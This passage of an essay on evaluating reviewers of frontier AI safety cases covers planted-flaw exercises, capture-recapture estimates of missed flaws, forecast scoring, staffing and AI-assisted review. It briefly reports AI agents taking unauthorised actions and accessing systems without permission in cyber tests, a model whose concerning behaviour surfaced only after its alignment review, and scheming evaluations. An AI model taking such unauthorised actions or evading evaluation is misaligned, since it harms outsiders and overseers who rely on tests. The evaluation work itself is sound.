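The most direct method is for someone outside the review team to add a few flaws that should invalidate a safety case to a copy of it, then count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the pharmacy has repaired its case by testing the filter on 300 of the model's real mistakes. That person could change "real mistakes" to "mistakes written by staff", or delete the sentence saying that all 300 came from the model now on the website.

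Software testers have used this method since the 1970s. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces it to Mills, who planted artificial bugs in programs in 1972. The paper also reports the main objection to the method, that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was far too easy, so Litvak made harder errors by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Seven errors got past every AI system, and all seven were deletions. For example, one paper had lost its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the omission. In a safety case, the organiser could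 delete the sentence stating how many test runs the developer discarded. Human reviewers also struggle to notice what a developer leaves out, so an exercise should contain several flaws like this.

A small exercise is weak evidence of how well a team detects flaws. A team that finds 3 of 4 planted flaws has a detection rate of 75% on that test, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. A team that normally finds 19% of flaws would find at least three of the four about one time in 40. Finding 30 of 40 narrows the interval to about 59% to 87%.

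Measuring improvement is even harder. The organiser would need about 150 planted flaws before the training and another 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share that reviewers find, at the 5% significance level. With four flaws in each case and four person-months for each review, that would take 75 reviews, or 300 person-months.

Testing reviewers on short extracts takes much less work. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of machine-learning experiments, typically about 1,000 words long, and changed around 2% of the text to introduce one flaw. In some, one method got more tuning than the one it was compared with. A reviewer could read several of these in an afternoon, but short extracts don't test whether reviewers notice that page 200 of a safety case contradicts page 10.

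The organiser can also be wrong about what counts as a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in computer science check a sample of items, and estimated that 86% were valid. A reviewer who doesn't flag an invalid item may be right, so a second expert should check the planted flaws before anyone uses them.

To measure false objections, an organiser also needs to give reviewers copies without planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean version of each paper and three versions with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. Published frontier safety cases have many flaws of their own, so an organiser would have to ask an independent expert which objections to the clean copy are justified.

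Clean copies would also show whether training has made reviewers better or only stricter. In a randomised trial published in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2004 and summarised by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing nonprofit, trained peer reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones but were also more likely to recommend rejection. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. An institute should therefore expect modest gains from a training course and test its staff again after six months.

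### Estimating from the overlap between two teams

Two teams can estimate how many flaws they missed without anybody planting any. They review the same case separately and then compare their lists. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team A found 6 of team B's 10 flaws, or 60%. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, team A found about 60% of those too, so the total is about 12/0.6 = 20. In general,

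N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number they both found. The teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves about four.

Biologists use this formula to count wild animals. They catch and mark some deer, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Basin applied it to two software testers in 1973, and Eick and colleagues later applied it to inspections, in which people read a software document to find defects.

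The estimate of 20 is rough. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range. A standard approximation puts the range here at about 16 to 25, so the teams may have missed anywhere from zero to nine.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose a case has 40 flaws. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 subtle ones. On average, each team finds 18 flaws and 13 are on both lists, so the formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the teams have found 23, so they think they have missed two, but they have missed 17. Most of the overlap is obvious flaws, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Two teams that learned the same method and know equally little about how the company trains its models could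 easily underestimate what they missed in this way.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA software professionals had inspected. The documents contained between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five inspectors, the best versions had a median error of 5% to 16%.

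An institute can't afford four full reviews of every case, but it may not need them. The notes that the six reviewers of Google DeepMind's case wrote on first reading, for example, could serve as six separate inspections. Briand and colleagues recommend a method that looks at how many flaws only one reader noticed, since a large number suggests that there are others nobody noticed. In its simplest form, the estimate for k readers is

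N = S + f × (k − 1) / k

where S is the number of different flaws found and f is the number that only one reader found. If six readers find 20 flaws and only one reader noticed each of nine of them, the estimate is 20 + 9 × 5/6, or about 27.

This version assumes that all the readers are equally good. Briand and colleagues warn that the assumption fails when a company uses inspections to train junior engineers, and an institute would have the same problem with trainee reviewers. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, proposes correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. To do this, an institute would first need several cases in which it eventually learned the true number of flaws.

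Somebody also has to decide when two objections are the same. In the NASA experiments, inspectors sometimes found one defect in different places and described it differently, so two people merged the lists (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*). Suppose one of the pharmacy's reviewers writes "the test answers are unrepresentative" and another "the filter can't handle vague doses". If the organiser counts these as one flaw, the overlap in the first example might rise from 6 to 7, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 17.

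Mistaken objections, by contrast, make the estimate too high, because two teams seldom make the same mistake. If two of each team's unshared objections are wrong, the corrected estimate is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. The organiser should remove mistaken objections before counting.

### Recording predictions

Reviewers can also write down what they expect to happen, and how confident they are, before people start using the model. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose a reviewer gives a 10% chance that the pharmacy's chatbot will exceed its promised error rate within six months. If it does, the reviewer scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while a colleague who said 40% gets a better (lower) score of 0.36.

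Predictions about catastrophes are almost useless for measuring what reviewers have learned. Anthropic and both sets of reviewers thought that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and no such catastrophe has happened. But if, hypothetically, one reviewer had put the chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, the lack of a catastrophe would favour the first estimate by a factor of only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05.

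Mythos Preview is probably the nearest thing to a real test, because its most concerning behaviour emerged only after its 24-hour alignment review. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test thoroughly in a short time. A reviewer who had written "80% sure that the tests have shown us the worst of this model" would have been wrong. The example is imperfect because Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a forecast to check.

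Reviewers need to word their predictions carefully, as the unauthorised actions in AISI's cyber tests show. Most of these actions were by Mythos 5, and according to The Record, they occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had turned off some safeguards and given the agents internet access. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic's reply that these conditions were "not representative of any of our production models". If a reviewer had predicted that Mythos 5 wouldn't attack outsiders that year, the reviewer and the company could disagree about whether the prediction had failed. The reviewer should have specified which safeguards would be on, whether tests counted, and who would decide.

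The record of incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company reported three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July. In a later assessment, Anthropic counted four. It had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. Anyone who scored predictions in early August would have used the wrong count.

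Reviewers can get quicker answers by predicting test results. For example, before rerunning Google DeepMind's scheming tests on a model with memory and better tools, they could write down how much they expect the scores to rise. Comparing their predictions with the results would show whether they can tell strong evidence from weak, though not whether they can foresee accidents. The four-month limit on the company's case was also a prediction. If the period is counted from the paper's publication in May 2025, it ended before the company reported results for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

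### Giving new reviewers an old case

An institute can also give trainees a safety case that somebody else has already reviewed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this for new reviewers. An expert runs a workshop on a small, narrow case, and the trainees compare their methods and findings with the original team's.

Google DeepMind's case would be a good choice because the review lists all 20 defeaters. The ten that the company hadn't raised would test whether a trainee can find something new. The trainees must not have read the review, which may rule out some of the best candidates in a field this small.

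The old review is an incomplete answer key. When the team returned to its initial notes at the end of the project, it found four significant points that nobody had developed. One was that the company treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might manage it only some of the time. Another was the confusion between inability and control that later spoiled the attempt to reuse the case for RobotCorp. A trainee who raised either point would get no credit if the organiser marked answers against only the final list.

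An expert therefore has to judge any objection that isn't on the list, and experts disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which two safety experts rated AI-written defeaters and showed little agreement. At least two people should mark the trainees' work without seeing each other's marks. If they often disagree, a trainee's score may depend mostly on who marked the work.

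Repeating an old review is the easiest of these exercises to organise and probably the best one to start with. Planted flaws give a more trustworthy detection rate, so an institute should add them once it has enough people to write and check them.

### How many reviewers an institute would need

Suppose developers submit 20 safety cases a year, each case needs two rounds of review, and each round takes four person-months, as it did for Google DeepMind's case. The institute would then need 20 × 2 × 4 = 160 person-months of review a year, or about 13 full-time reviewers. If each reviewer has ten months a year for reviewing after leave, training and exercises like the ones above, the institute needs 16. The table changes one assumption at a time and, for simplicity, assumes each reviewer has all twelve months for reviewing.

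| Change | Person-months a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 13 |
| The second round takes half as long | 120 | 10 |
| A second team repeats the first round for one case in four | 180 | 15 |
| Each case needs three rounds | 240 | 20 |
| Developers submit 50 cases | 400 | 33 |
| A round takes 12 person-months | 480 | 40 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because Google DeepMind's case was only one published paper. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. On the other hand, some reviewers of Google DeepMind's case were new to safety cases, and a law could require developers to supply the material that the team had to reconstruct.

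Annual totals also don't show how busy individual months are. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on 22 September 2026. If three safety cases had arrived together with a one-month deadline, the first round alone would have occupied 12 of the 13 reviewers. The institute would need spare staff, a longer deadline or permission to start reviewing drafts.

### Help from AI

AI could reduce these numbers, but nobody appears to have measured how many decisive flaws it finds in a frontier AI safety case. In the closest study, Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found some real problems, but they also invented some and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The models they used, such as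 GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now well out of date.

Later models do well at finding errors in scientific papers. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the weakest system found 30. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. In *PRISM* (2026), one AI reviewer found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. The list presumably leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed, so both figures may be too high.

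Ebadian and colleagues asked models to choose between a sound experiment and a copy with one flaw. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 78% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for some models, so this score probably understates how well Opus 5 would do on ordinary flaws.

The mistakes are more worrying than the score. Models sometimes chose the flawed experiment because it seemed more specific, more open or closer to common practice. In one example, a model identified an information leak in a design but counted the disclosure of the leak in the design's favor. A model like that might credit the pharmacy for stating clearly that staff wrote all 1,000 of the filter's test answers.

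Even so, using AI for a first pass looks worthwhile. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each paper in Litvak's test. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each comment, checking them all takes less than two working days, compared with about 80 for a four-month review. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong, but checking them would take so little time that the first pass could be useful even if an institute discarded most of them.

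Using several different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. Litvak found that repeat runs of the same model caught no additional errors, whereas all the systems together caught 93. But agreement between AI reviewers can be misleading. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to object, all wrongly agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. If AI reviewers also share blind spots, an overlap estimate based on two of them will be too low.

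AI may save fewer staff than we would expect from these detection rates. If it cut a quarter of the work from every round, the institute would need ten reviewers instead of 13. But AI is best at reading a document and listing doubts, which was already the quickest part of the Google DeepMind review. It would help less with interviewing employees or working out how a company actually uses its model. The institute might do better to keep all 13 reviewers and find more flaws.

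Confidentiality complicates the choice of model. Anthropic is unlikely to let reviewers send its draft to OpenAI's servers, and if they used Claude, they would be relying on Anthropic's own product to help judge the company. Running a downloadable model on the institute's own computers would avoid both problems, though it might find fewer flaws.

An institute that uses AI in its reviews should still test its staff without it, because a good joint score doesn't show which flaws the staff found. It could also build an exercise entirely from planted flaws that several AI reviewers have missed, since those are the ones it will need people to find.
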